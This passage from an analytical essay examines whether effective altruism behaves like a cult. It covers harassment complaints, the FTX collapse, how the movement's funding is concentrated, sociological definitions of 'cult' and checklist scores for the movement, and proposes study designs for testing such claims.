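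The team said it had already acted on some of the other cases *Time* described, partly by keeping accused men away from its events. The Centre also commissioned a survey about harassment at the end of 2023. But it can bar people only from its own events, not from private parties or group houses in Berkeley, where much of the trouble is likely to happen.

Brian Berkey, a philosopher at Penn who has long supported the movement, told 34th Street Magazine that every social movement has bad apples. He accepted that effective altruists had often failed to condemn them, but didn't think this was unique to the movement. Harrington partly agrees. She attributes the behaviour to male desire and status-seeking, which recur in tight-knit groups of believers, but thinks effective altruists were especially exposed because they believed reason could overcome such drives.

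Both could be right about the cause, but neither fully explains how people responded to complaints. Some women said that others had weighed their complaints against the good the accused man might do in his career. A church or a company may also protect a valuable man, but the movement's own methods can be used to justify it. That justification is bad even by the movement's own methods, because it doesn't count the women who leave or everyone who stops trusting the organisation.

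An Atlas Fellowship participant whom the magazine calls Alice said that on the last night an instructor took her away from the party, set a timer and argued that biology might explain why men did better in effective altruism. She was crying when the timer went off. Hassan explained that members are supposed to discuss any idea if the speaker has evidence and good faith. That rule is reasonable in a seminar but much less so around midnight at a residential camp, when a staff member is talking to a teenager.

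Seven accounts are too few to estimate how common harassment is. Men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.2 in 2024, compared with 6.9 for everyone else, which suggests a persistent but modest difference among those who stayed.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Torres recounts that Bankman-Fried's connection with the movement began in 2012, when he met William MacAskill over lunch. He later worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism and sat on its board. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with colleagues and lenders from the movement. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019.

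In 2018 Alameda's other managers and about half of its staff quit, complaining of poor record-keeping and dishonesty. *Time* reported in March 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the movement, including MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, about Bankman-Fried's character and management. The warnings apparently didn't allege fraud, and the leaders may have taken the dispute for a bitter falling-out between founders, which is common in start-ups.

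In 2022 Beckstead ran the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's money, and MacAskill advised it. Both men were also trustees of Effective Ventures, which received some of that money. That spring MacAskill put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was trying to buy Twitter. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

FTX collapsed that November, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

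A law firm working for Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, concluded that the British trustees had acted quickly and properly to protect the charity's funds after the collapse. Neither inquiry settled what the leaders should have done about the warnings in 2018. Some members asked for a broader investigation, but the movement never published one.

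The theft was mainly an ordinary failure of oversight. FTX had no functioning board and hardly any financial controls, and Sequoia, a venture capital firm outside the movement, also missed the problem when it invested more than $200 million. Closeness did help Bankman-Fried get started, because the movement supplied his first staff and much of his early capital, and gave him a reputation for unselfishness that few crypto traders had. It also meant that the people best placed to hear warnings about him were his friends, who later depended on him for money. Coleman's diamond merchants would have spread the word about a cheat, but the warnings about Bankman-Fried reached several leaders and mostly went no further.

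Effective Ventures paid FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. MacAskill and Beckstead left Effective Ventures' boards. The group also decided to split up, so that organisations such as Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours would each have their own trustees. This is an improvement, because one board had been overseeing several organisations that were supposed to advise donors independently. But the new trustees may still come from the same circle, since changing the legal structure doesn't change who knows whom.

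In the winter of 2023–24, 46% of members wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it had, and 26% disagreed. About 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, but under 3% had stopped donating.

People in the network can also be forgiving. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and dated Bankman-Fried, pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against him. Jacobin reports that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired her for its administrative staff, causing considerable uproar. It is fair to ask whether a stranger with the same record would have got the job, though people who have served a sentence do need work.

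### Where the money goes

Bankman-Fried's fall removed one of the movement's two main sources of money. According to *The “effective altruism” movement is louder than it is large*, a rough estimate from 2021 put donors' commitments at $46 billion, much of it paper wealth. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues accounted for over a third of the total, and Dustin Moskovitz for almost half. Moskovitz's share has mattered even more since. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives a total of over $1 billion for 2025 in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Nearly four-fifths came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and a little over $200 million came from other donors.

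Jacobin complained in November 2026 that this money increasingly ends up with other effective altruists, which it called a "playground and safety net" for a privileged few. Its main figures come from a public database, which showed that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to work on long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development.

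The database is incomplete, since Coefficient Giving's own total is at least $160 million higher. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* had warned earlier that up to half of the year's spending on global catastrophic risks might be missing. The table shows how much the omission could matter if the true total was $1 billion.

| Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 | Long-term and existential risk | Global health and development |
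|---|---|---|
| As in Jacobin | $490 million (58%) | $150 million (18%) |
| If all the missing money went to long-term risk | $650 million (65%) | $150 million (15%) |
| If all the missing money went to global health | $490 million (49%) | $310 million (31%) |

Jacobin is therefore right about this funder's priorities, but it presents the figures as a measure of the whole movement. They leave out most of the $427 million that GiveWell directed that year, with malaria as its largest area. Some of that money came from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two totals would count it twice. Even if all $150 million overlapped, global health still received at least $427 million from the two organisations, not far below the $490 million for long-term risks. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, similarly argues that most of the movement looks nothing like the headlines about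 AI.

"Increasingly" is also doubtful. In Jacco's figures, spending on building the movement itself fell by 21% between 2022 and 2024, while spending on global health fell by 9%. (2022 was an unusual year, and funders may file some recruitment under AI safety instead.)

It is harder to judge whether a grant for AI safety counts as effective altruists paying one another. Coefficient Giving made over 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. A computer science professor who takes such a grant may have no interest in the movement. Nobody seems to have counted how many recipients are effective altruists, so Jacobin's headline could be true of these grants, but its figures don't establish that.

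The best evidence for Jacobin's argument comes from programmes that train people for the field. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with about 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, many presumably at organisations with the same funder. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, discloses in a footnote to his letter that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025. The grants began six years before she joined, and she had spent a decade as a data scientist at Uber, so there is no reason to suspect favouritism. But the head of the largest funder is now married to an employee of one of its grantees, so someone else should decide on that grantee's next grant.

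Jacobin also argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, because Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion. That valuation reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn. It doesn't show how much anyone is spending on AI safety, let alone how much of that money comes from people free to criticise AI companies.

Concentrated funding would be a problem even if people in the movement didn't know each other. A researcher who depends on one foundation will hesitate to criticise ideas it favours, and some of Cremer and Kemp's reviewers apparently hesitated for this reason. Friendship makes this worse when a grantmaker can't easily refuse a friend, but a large donor would have much the same power without such friendships.

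### Compared with other close-knit groups

Academic fields are close-knit too. Scholars review one another's papers and grant applications, and in a 2008 survey of leading American universities, 36% of professors had a partner who was also an academic. Harassment is also common in academia, where the US National Academies estimated in 2018 that more than half of women on academic staff had experienced some form of it. But a historian who falls out with one department can usually apply to others with different funders.

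Start-up circles probably resemble the movement's core most closely. Founders hire friends, live with colleagues and raise money from people they meet at parties. Customers and investors eventually notice when a company's product fails, although at FTX, itself a start-up, they noticed much too late. In political parties, staff and volunteers work very long hours, date one another and protect colleagues who behave badly out of loyalty. But rival parties have good reason to expose that behaviour, and voters can remove the people responsible.

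Congregations combine worship, friendship, marriage and money, and some have handled abuse far worse than effective altruists did. In 2022 investigators found that staff of the Southern Baptist Convention, America's largest Protestant denomination, had kept a private list of hundreds of accused ministers while its leaders resisted reform.

Close ties and the abuse of them are therefore ordinary. The core of effective altruism differs in that so much of its money comes from one source, and the people it is trying to help can't easily complain. Churchgoers can complain about a sermon and customers can ask for a refund, but a family in Malawi that gets a bednet has no vote at GiveWell, and people who haven't been born yet can't say whether money was spent well on their behalf. Trials partly make up for this in global health. In AI safety, the people who judge the work often do it themselves,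 fund it, or used to live with someone who does.

Leaving has become easier, at least for AI researchers. Berger complains that his foundation now competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. A safety researcher who quarrels with Coefficient Giving can work for one of those companies or a government institute instead.

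## The word "cult" and how claims about closed groups are tested

Critics who call effective altruism a cult usually mean that it controls and harms its members, not just that its core is close-knit. But for much of the twentieth century, sociologists used "cult" for groups too loosely organised to control anyone, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

### From loose groups to controlling ones

In 1932 the sociologist Howard Becker distinguished cults from churches, denominations and sects. He described a sect as small, strict and exclusive, while a cult hardly had members, only people who shared an interest in some private religious experience and came and went as they liked. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge later classified groups by their origins instead. A sect breaks away from an existing religion, while a cult brings something new into a society, so Christianity was a cult in ancient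 Rome. Neither definition depends on how a group treats the people in it.

In popular use, a cult is a group that uses deception, isolation and pressure to dominate its members, usually for the benefit of a leader. This meaning dates mostly from the 1970s, when parents were alarmed by how completely some new religions absorbed their adult children. It took hold after 1978, when more than 900 members of Jim Jones's Peoples Temple died at Jonestown in Guyana.

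Many sociologists of religion now say "new religious movement" instead of "cult". One of them, Eileen Barker, studied the Unification Church (the "Moonies") to test whether it brainwashed recruits. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she followed about a thousand people who went to its residential workshops around London in 1979. About 90% never joined, and fewer than 4% were still full-time members two years later, so any brainwashing at the workshops was largely ineffective.

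James Richardson, who works on sociology and law, argued in 1993 that scholars should give up the word "cult" because its popular meaning had overwhelmed the technical one and could prejudice a court. The psychologist Jeffrey Pfeifer had just published an experiment that supports his argument. Pfeifer gave students the same account of a young man's training in a demanding group, but told some that the group was the Moonies, others that it was the US Marines, and others that it was a Catholic seminary. The students who were told it was the Moonies judged the treatment more harshly.

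Scholars who study coercion object that the neutral term can make an abusive group sound like just another faith. It also leaves out groups that aren't religious, such as the Marxist organisation in California where the sociologist Janja Lalich spent about ten years. Benjamin Zablocki thought his fellow sociologists had dismissed brainwashing too quickly because they had looked for it in recruitment. He believed it mainly affects people who have already joined, by making leaving seem unbearable. Barker's figures can't rule that out for the few who stayed.

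Neither "new religious movement" nor "cult" suits effective altruism well, because the first term assumes that it is a religion and the second that it does harm. One member argued on the EA Forum that people should drop the comparison and say what the movement does wrong. If it advertises too aggressively, for example, that is bad whether or not cults do it too.

### Scoring the movement

The best-known checklists are meant to break the accusation into parts. In 1961 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described eight features of "thought reform", based on interviews with 40 people who had gone through it in Communist China. Their captors or teachers controlled what they could hear and say (*milieu control*) and staged events to seem spontaneous or destined (*mystical manipulation*). They divided the world into pure and impure (*demand for purity*) and made people confess (*cult of confession*).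 Nobody could question the doctrine (*sacred science*), and stock phrases cut thinking short (*loading the language*). People whose experience contradicted the doctrine were expected to trust the doctrine (*doctrine over person*). Outsiders were treated as having no real right to exist (*dispensing of existence*).

Effective altruism has plenty of jargon, and "value drift" can work like one of the stock phrases Lifton described. But any one of his eight features is common on its own, and he was describing environments, often prisons, where all eight operated together.

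Lalich and the psychologist Michael Langone drew up a longer list for families and former members. In an EA Forum post, one effective altruist used a 14-item version to score the movement and gave it 3.9 out of 14. The table puts those scores beside rough ones for a Catholic monastery, an American medical residency (the years of hospital training after medical school) and a presidential campaign.

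| Item, shortened | Effective altruism | Monastery | Medical residency | Political campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zealous commitment to a living leader | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Preoccupied with recruiting | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Preoccupied with making money | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discourages or punishes dissent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Numbs doubt with chanting, exhausting work and so on | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
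| Leaders dictate how members live | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Elitist, with a special mission | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Us against them | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leader answers to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exalted ends justify bad means | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leaders use guilt to control members | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Members cut ties and give up personal goals | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes up an inordinate amount of time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
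| Members must or should mix only with one another | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.9 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Other members thought some of the movement's scores were too low. One wanted at least 0.25 for guilt and about 0.2 for discouraging dissent. Someone also objected to the zero for devotion to a leader, since some people had owned stickers with the question of what Sam Bankman-Fried would do. The scorer raised elitism from 0.2 to 0.5 after a reader pointed out that a "special mission to save humanity" described a good part of the movement. Someone else thought 0.5 was too high for letting the ends justify the means, because effective altruists firmly reject that idea.

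If the scorer had accepted the numbers others proposed, the total would have stayed between about 3.7 and 4.4. The total depends much more on which effective altruist the scorer has in mind. Someone who gives by standing order doesn't spend an inordinate amount of time on the movement, which removes one point. A researcher who works, lives and socialises with other members might score at least half a point higher for mixing mostly with insiders.

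The members also disagreed about how to interpret a score. The original scorer thought no community would get zero under strict enough standards. A critic replied that if every group deserves half a point for something, effective altruism should get its half point too. That is consistent, but it makes the total useless until someone has scored other groups to compare.

The political campaign scores as the most cult-like of the four, and effective altruism scores about the same as a hospital. Peoples Temple would presumably have scored close to 14, so the list can separate extreme cases from ordinary ones. It is much less useful for groups in between, because it mostly measures intensity and weights every item equally, so that fundraising counts as much as cutting people off from their families.

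A monk spends years as a novice and under temporary vows before he commits for life, so he knows what he is agreeing to. A residency ends on a date known in advance, and the doctor leaves with a valuable qualification. A campaign ends on election day. The list doesn't cover any of this. A revised version does add a fifteenth item, that the most loyal members can't imagine life outside the group and often fear reprisals if they leave, which is probably more informative than most of the other 14. Lalich and Langone warn that their list is not a scale for deciding whether a group is a cult. It works better as a set of questions about particular practices.

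### The case for the word

In 2024, Ari Schulman made a case for the word "cult" in The New Atlantis, the journal about technology and society that he edits. He largely admires "Normie EA", his name for the part of the movement that buys mosquito nets. "Weird EA" is the part with group houses, four-day rationality workshops at $3,900 and former members who talk about leaving as if they had lost their faith. Schulman sees in it self-denial for the rank and file, perks for the "high priests" and a belief that a corrupt world will fall.

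Many movements have a strange fringe, but Schulman claims that effective altruism can't keep its own in check because it has no principle for deciding when a person has done enough. Julia Wise, a former president of Giving What We Can, tells people they may take the parts of the philosophy that work for them. Schulman replies that this requires borrowing from another ethical system, which effective altruism would have to condemn as irrational.

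He also thinks that the feelings effective altruists dismiss as biases carry information, much as prices do in a market. If you come across a drowning child while watching a livestream of another child drowning in China, you feel pulled toward the child in front of you, who is also the one you can reach. Schulman doesn't spell out how this bears on the charge of cultishness. Someone who has learned to explain away loyalty, guilt and unease might also explain away the feeling that their group is treating them badly, which would be an example of what Lifton calls "doctrine over person".

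But Singer would also save the nearer child, because that is the one a rescuer can save. People often borrow from several moralities. A principle with no built-in limit is harmful mainly when people apply it without one, and the typical pledger gives no more than 10%. Schulman also treats effective altruists and rationalists as almost the same people, so some of his oddest examples, including the workshops, apply more to the rationalists.

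The case is stronger for the recruitment of teenagers. Cherwell's *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me*, a memoir in Oxford's student newspaper, describes a ten-day summer school called Leaf in 2022. Leaf put up sixth-formers in an Oxford college at a cost of more than £2,000 each, took them to restaurants and bowling alleys, and taught them to compare causes. The students heard that they came from a highly competitive pool of future decision-makers, and watched videos that portrayed Bankman-Fried as a saint. Discussions tended to end with the risk of human extinction ranked above poverty and climate change, although not everyone was convinced.

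At a conference in Berlin, the writer, who was barely 17 and had first heard of the movement about a month earlier, asked the others at the table whether it was really a cult. They nodded, and most cheerfully admitted to a "quasi-religious fanaticism" in the organisation hosting them.

An adult can discount such flattery more easily than a 16-year-old can. An organisation that pays for everything is also well placed to decide which ideas sound sensible. The memoir describes a private language used first for choosing charities and then for deciding what makes a life worthwhile. Yet the teenagers argued back. They thought Bankman-Fried's plan to get rich and give it away was "blindingly shortsighted", and one complained that nobody was asking about the systems that caused the problems.

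The writer later left the movement, apparently without trouble, but remained vegetarian, stayed with a girlfriend from that time and still tended to worry about having a meaningful career. The writer's main regret about the other students is that too many came for the free trips and essay prizes and never absorbed the moral lesson. Iannaccone and Berman would recognise these students as free riders attracted by a subsidy. If the group had a powerful hold on its recruits, the problem would instead be that they absorbed its teaching too completely.

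Torres, who worked near the movement before turning against it, published a long article called "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult" in December 2025 and repeated the accusation in another article in September 2026. Much of the later article is about how the leaders live. William MacAskill said on television that he gave away half his income, while, according to a publicist who spoke to Torres, he had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his book. He celebrated its release at a restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438. Effective Ventures bought a manor house near Oxford for about $18.5 million, and Torres says most members learned of it only from a critical tweet.

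Members had good reason to be annoyed about the house, and some asked on the EA Forum why anyone had bought it. The purchase shows a failure of openness, and perhaps hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that leaders controlled anyone. A budget for promoting a book isn't personal income. The real loss on the house depends on its resale price and the running costs in the meantime, whereas Schulman divides the full purchase price by the cost of saving a life to get 3,458 lives. Effective Ventures put the house on the market in 2024.

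### The case against

A person can leave effective altruism by no longer turning up. Most pledgers who stop recording donations never tell Giving What We Can, and nobody pursues them. The movement has no initiation, no fee and no leader who can order members to move house or end a marriage. Singer, MacAskill and Toby Ord are very influential, but members publicly disagree with all three.

An argument on the EA Forum focuses on what makes a group hard to leave. A group can ask more of its members if they would suffer badly by leaving, so a cult deliberately makes leaving more painful, for instance by making people drop their friends. Effective altruism doesn't do this on purpose, but many members make leaving harder for themselves because they like to live with, work for and date other effective altruists.

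The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but it matters less to a member who wants to leave and would lose a job, a room and a partner. The freedom to leave is therefore a very good defence of the movement as a whole, but a weaker defence of its core.

The lack of a single leader has a similar weakness as a test. An abbot has great power over his monks, but he must follow a written rule and answer to superiors outside the monastery. A famous philosopher or major donor may have less power over any one person but answer to no superior.

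Published disagreement is harder to dismiss as evidence against the cult claim. Effective altruists have debated on a public website whether they belong to a cult, and have upvoted posts saying the movement is a bit like one. Few coercive groups would allow this. The openness has some limits, though. One member who wrote a post arguing that effective altruism is *not* a cult published it anonymously, to avoid becoming the first person readers associated with the subject, which may just have been sensible caution about search engines.

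Some people use the word "cult" because the movement's ideas sound bizarre. A 78-year-old newcomer with experience of cults wrote on the Forum about being strongly drawn to MacAskill's first book on giving, but being reminded of Scientology by worries about malevolent AI and people thousands of years from now. Odd beliefs can make members feel that outsiders won't understand, which may draw the group closer together. But beliefs can be odd and still be true and freely held, as with quantum mechanics.

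### Small groups nearby

A few groups on the edge of effective altruism and the rationalist community fit the popular meaning of "cult" much better than either does. Leverage Research, founded in 2011, tried among other things to improve people's minds through intensive psychological work. Zoe Curzi, a former member, later published a distressing account of her time there. Leverage also organised early effective altruism conferences called the EA Summits and a programme for promising young people called the Pareto Fellowship. One applicant to the fellowship described a strange interview, and someone else corroborated the description.

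*EA 1.0 vs EA 2.0*, a 2026 EA Forum post, argues that this makes Leverage a major part of the movement's history, and that a cult "infiltrated and took over EA". The writer is right that members seldom talk about this history, and anyone who ran the early conferences could shape who joined and what they heard. But "took over" is too strong, because the movement's largest evaluator and donors were outside Leverage. The post also acknowledges that effective altruists have since mostly pushed Leverage out.

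The Zizians, a tiny group around a blogger who writes as Ziz, are a far more extreme case. They took ideas about AI, animals and decision theory from the rationalists, then turned against the community. In 2019 several of them protested in masks at a reunion held by a rationalist organisation. Authorities have since linked people associated with the group to six deaths.

In "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", a 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some of these groups did no great harm. The worst tended to be isolated from the wider community, to believe that the fate of the world depended on them, and to spend long hours picking apart one another's psychology.

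On that account, the dangerous step was leaving a large, argumentative community for a small one where nobody argued back. The larger community still bears some blame, because it had attracted people who would act on unusual ideas and told them that the stakes were enormous. But critics can't simply blame effective altruism for the Zizians' conduct, any more than they could blame a diocese for a sect that left it. It would help to know whether communities of a similar size and age, such as those around yoga or radical politics, produce fewer such groups, but nobody seems to have counted them.

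### A political insult

The label became more common in 2026. In May the *New York Post* ran the story *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), which said the movement had "embedded" reporters in newsrooms such as Time, Bloomberg and NBC. *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, a supporter's blog post, correctly objects that the story never substantiates "cult-like". The critics quoted in the story call effective altruists egotistical, too fond of numbers, or too convenient for rich people who would rather not pay higher taxes, but none of them describes a member under anyone's control.

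The count of 80 journalists mostly measures funding. They held posts paid for by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gets some of its money from effective altruist foundations, or by two other programmes that the Centre for Effective Altruism recommends. The *Post* itself says that George Soros largely funds one of these two programmes. Readers should know who pays a reporter's salary, but taking a fellowship doesn't make someone a member of the funder's movement.

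In September the US Department of War joined in, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. The under secretary Emil Michael then told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). A day or so later, an account linked to the department posted a picture of President Trump with his fist raised and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (quoted in Mathur, *P(doom)*, 2026, in Imperial College London's student newspaper). *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The attention came from disputes over AI policy, since the administration wanted faster development and people connected with the movement had spent years funding work on the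 risks.

Singer answered in October, in a piece in Jamil's newsletter. He pointed to the lives that donors had saved through GiveWell's charities, and said that the administration attacking the movement had cut foreign aid. He also contrasted Trump's net approval rating of minus 26 with polling in *The Economist*, which found that a majority of people familiar with the movement's principles supported it.

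The lives saved are good evidence that the movement isn't worthless, but a controlling group could also save lives. The poll comparison is unfair because Trump's rating comes from the general public, while the movement's comes only from people who say they know about it, and they are presumably friendlier than average.

Many of those people may not know much about it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* discusses an earlier YouGov survey in which 22% of Americans said they were familiar with effective altruism. In a separate survey of 6,130 people, 19% said they had heard of it, but only 2.6% seemed to have heard of it after the most stringent checks. So only about one in seven of those who said they had heard of it probably had. If the same were true in a poll of people who said they were familiar with the movement, most of them would be reacting to its pleasant-sounding name.

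Those surveys are a few years old, and effective altruism is much better known now. *The Economist* may also have screened people more carefully. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports on a survey of about 5,600 American adults from early 2025, part of a series on awareness of the movement and attitudes towards it. A later wave with the same questions could show whether the attacks of 2026 changed many people's minds.

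### What good evidence would look like

Polls measure a group's reputation, but to find out whether it closes its members off from outsiders, researchers have to study the people who joined it, including those who left. Suppose 100 people join a group and 40 of them later leave. Six of the 60 who stay say the group harmed them, and so do 20 of the 40 who left. A survey of current members would put the rate of reported harm at 10%, and a survey of former members would put it at 50%, but the rate among everyone who joined is 26%.

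The movement's own surveys mostly share the bias of the survey of current members. Interviews with unhappy former members have the opposite bias, which can grow after people leave. In 1981 the psychologist Trudy Solomon found that former Moonies who had been through deprogramming, or had contact with anti-cult groups, thought worse of the church than those who hadn't. They might have come to understand their experience better or learned a new way to describe it.

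Researchers also need to separate selection effects from what the group does to people. For example, new members might have 12 close friends outside effective altruism when they join and eight two years later. If similar graduates who took jobs in other cities went from 12 to nine, moving and growing older would explain three of the four lost friendships and the movement at most one. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, so that critics don't blame the movement for all four, and a count from before members joined, so that defenders can't say these people never had many friends outside it.

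Selective programmes such as the Atlas Fellowship allow a better test, because they turn away many people who wanted to join. If one of them picked its best 200 applicants and then drew lots for 100 places, those admitted and those turned away would differ only by chance at the start. Researchers could ask both groups five years later about their work, friends, beliefs and mental health. With 100 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points, but not one much smaller. A summer school is only one way into the movement, so the result wouldn't settle what happens to people who move into a group house at 25.

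Both sides should also say in advance what would prove them wrong. Otherwise, a critic can treat a lack of complaints as a sign of fear and many complaints as a sign of abuse. A defender can say that people who left unhappy were a poor fit and that people who behaved badly were exceptions. No evidence would then change either person's mind. A critic who believes that membership cuts people off could predict that recruits will lose at least twice as many outside friends as similar people who didn't join, and agree to drop the claim if the prediction fails.

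The table compares the main kinds of evidence on effective altruism with Barker's study of the Moonies.

| Evidence | Comparison group? | Begins before people join? | Includes people who left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can's pledge records | No | No, at signing | Yes |
| Surveys of effective altruists | Rarely | No | Very few |
| Gleiberman's analysis of public documents | No | No | Only if they wrote something |
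| Press interviews and memoirs | No | Only from memory | Yes, but not a representative sample |
| Barker's study | Yes | Almost, at the first workshop | Yes |

The pledge records are the best evidence on effective altruism because they include people who stop. They are enough to reject the claim that ordinary pledgers can't leave, but they contain no information about pledgers' friends or beliefs.

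The interviews and memoirs are good evidence that particular things happened, and people don't need a control group to act on a complaint of harassment. But interviews and memoirs can't show how common an experience is. For example, the Cherwell memoir describes one easy departure, which doesn't show that most departures are easy.

Nobody has studied the movement's core the way Barker studied the Moonies. Such a study wouldn't be especially expensive. The Centre for Effective Altruism knows who applied to its conferences several years ago, including the people it turned down. An independent researcher could write to applicants who were narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected and ask how many of their close friends have nothing to do with effective altruism, who pays their salary, and whom they would call if they lost their home. If the two groups gave similar answers, it would be hard to argue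 that being accepted had cut people off.
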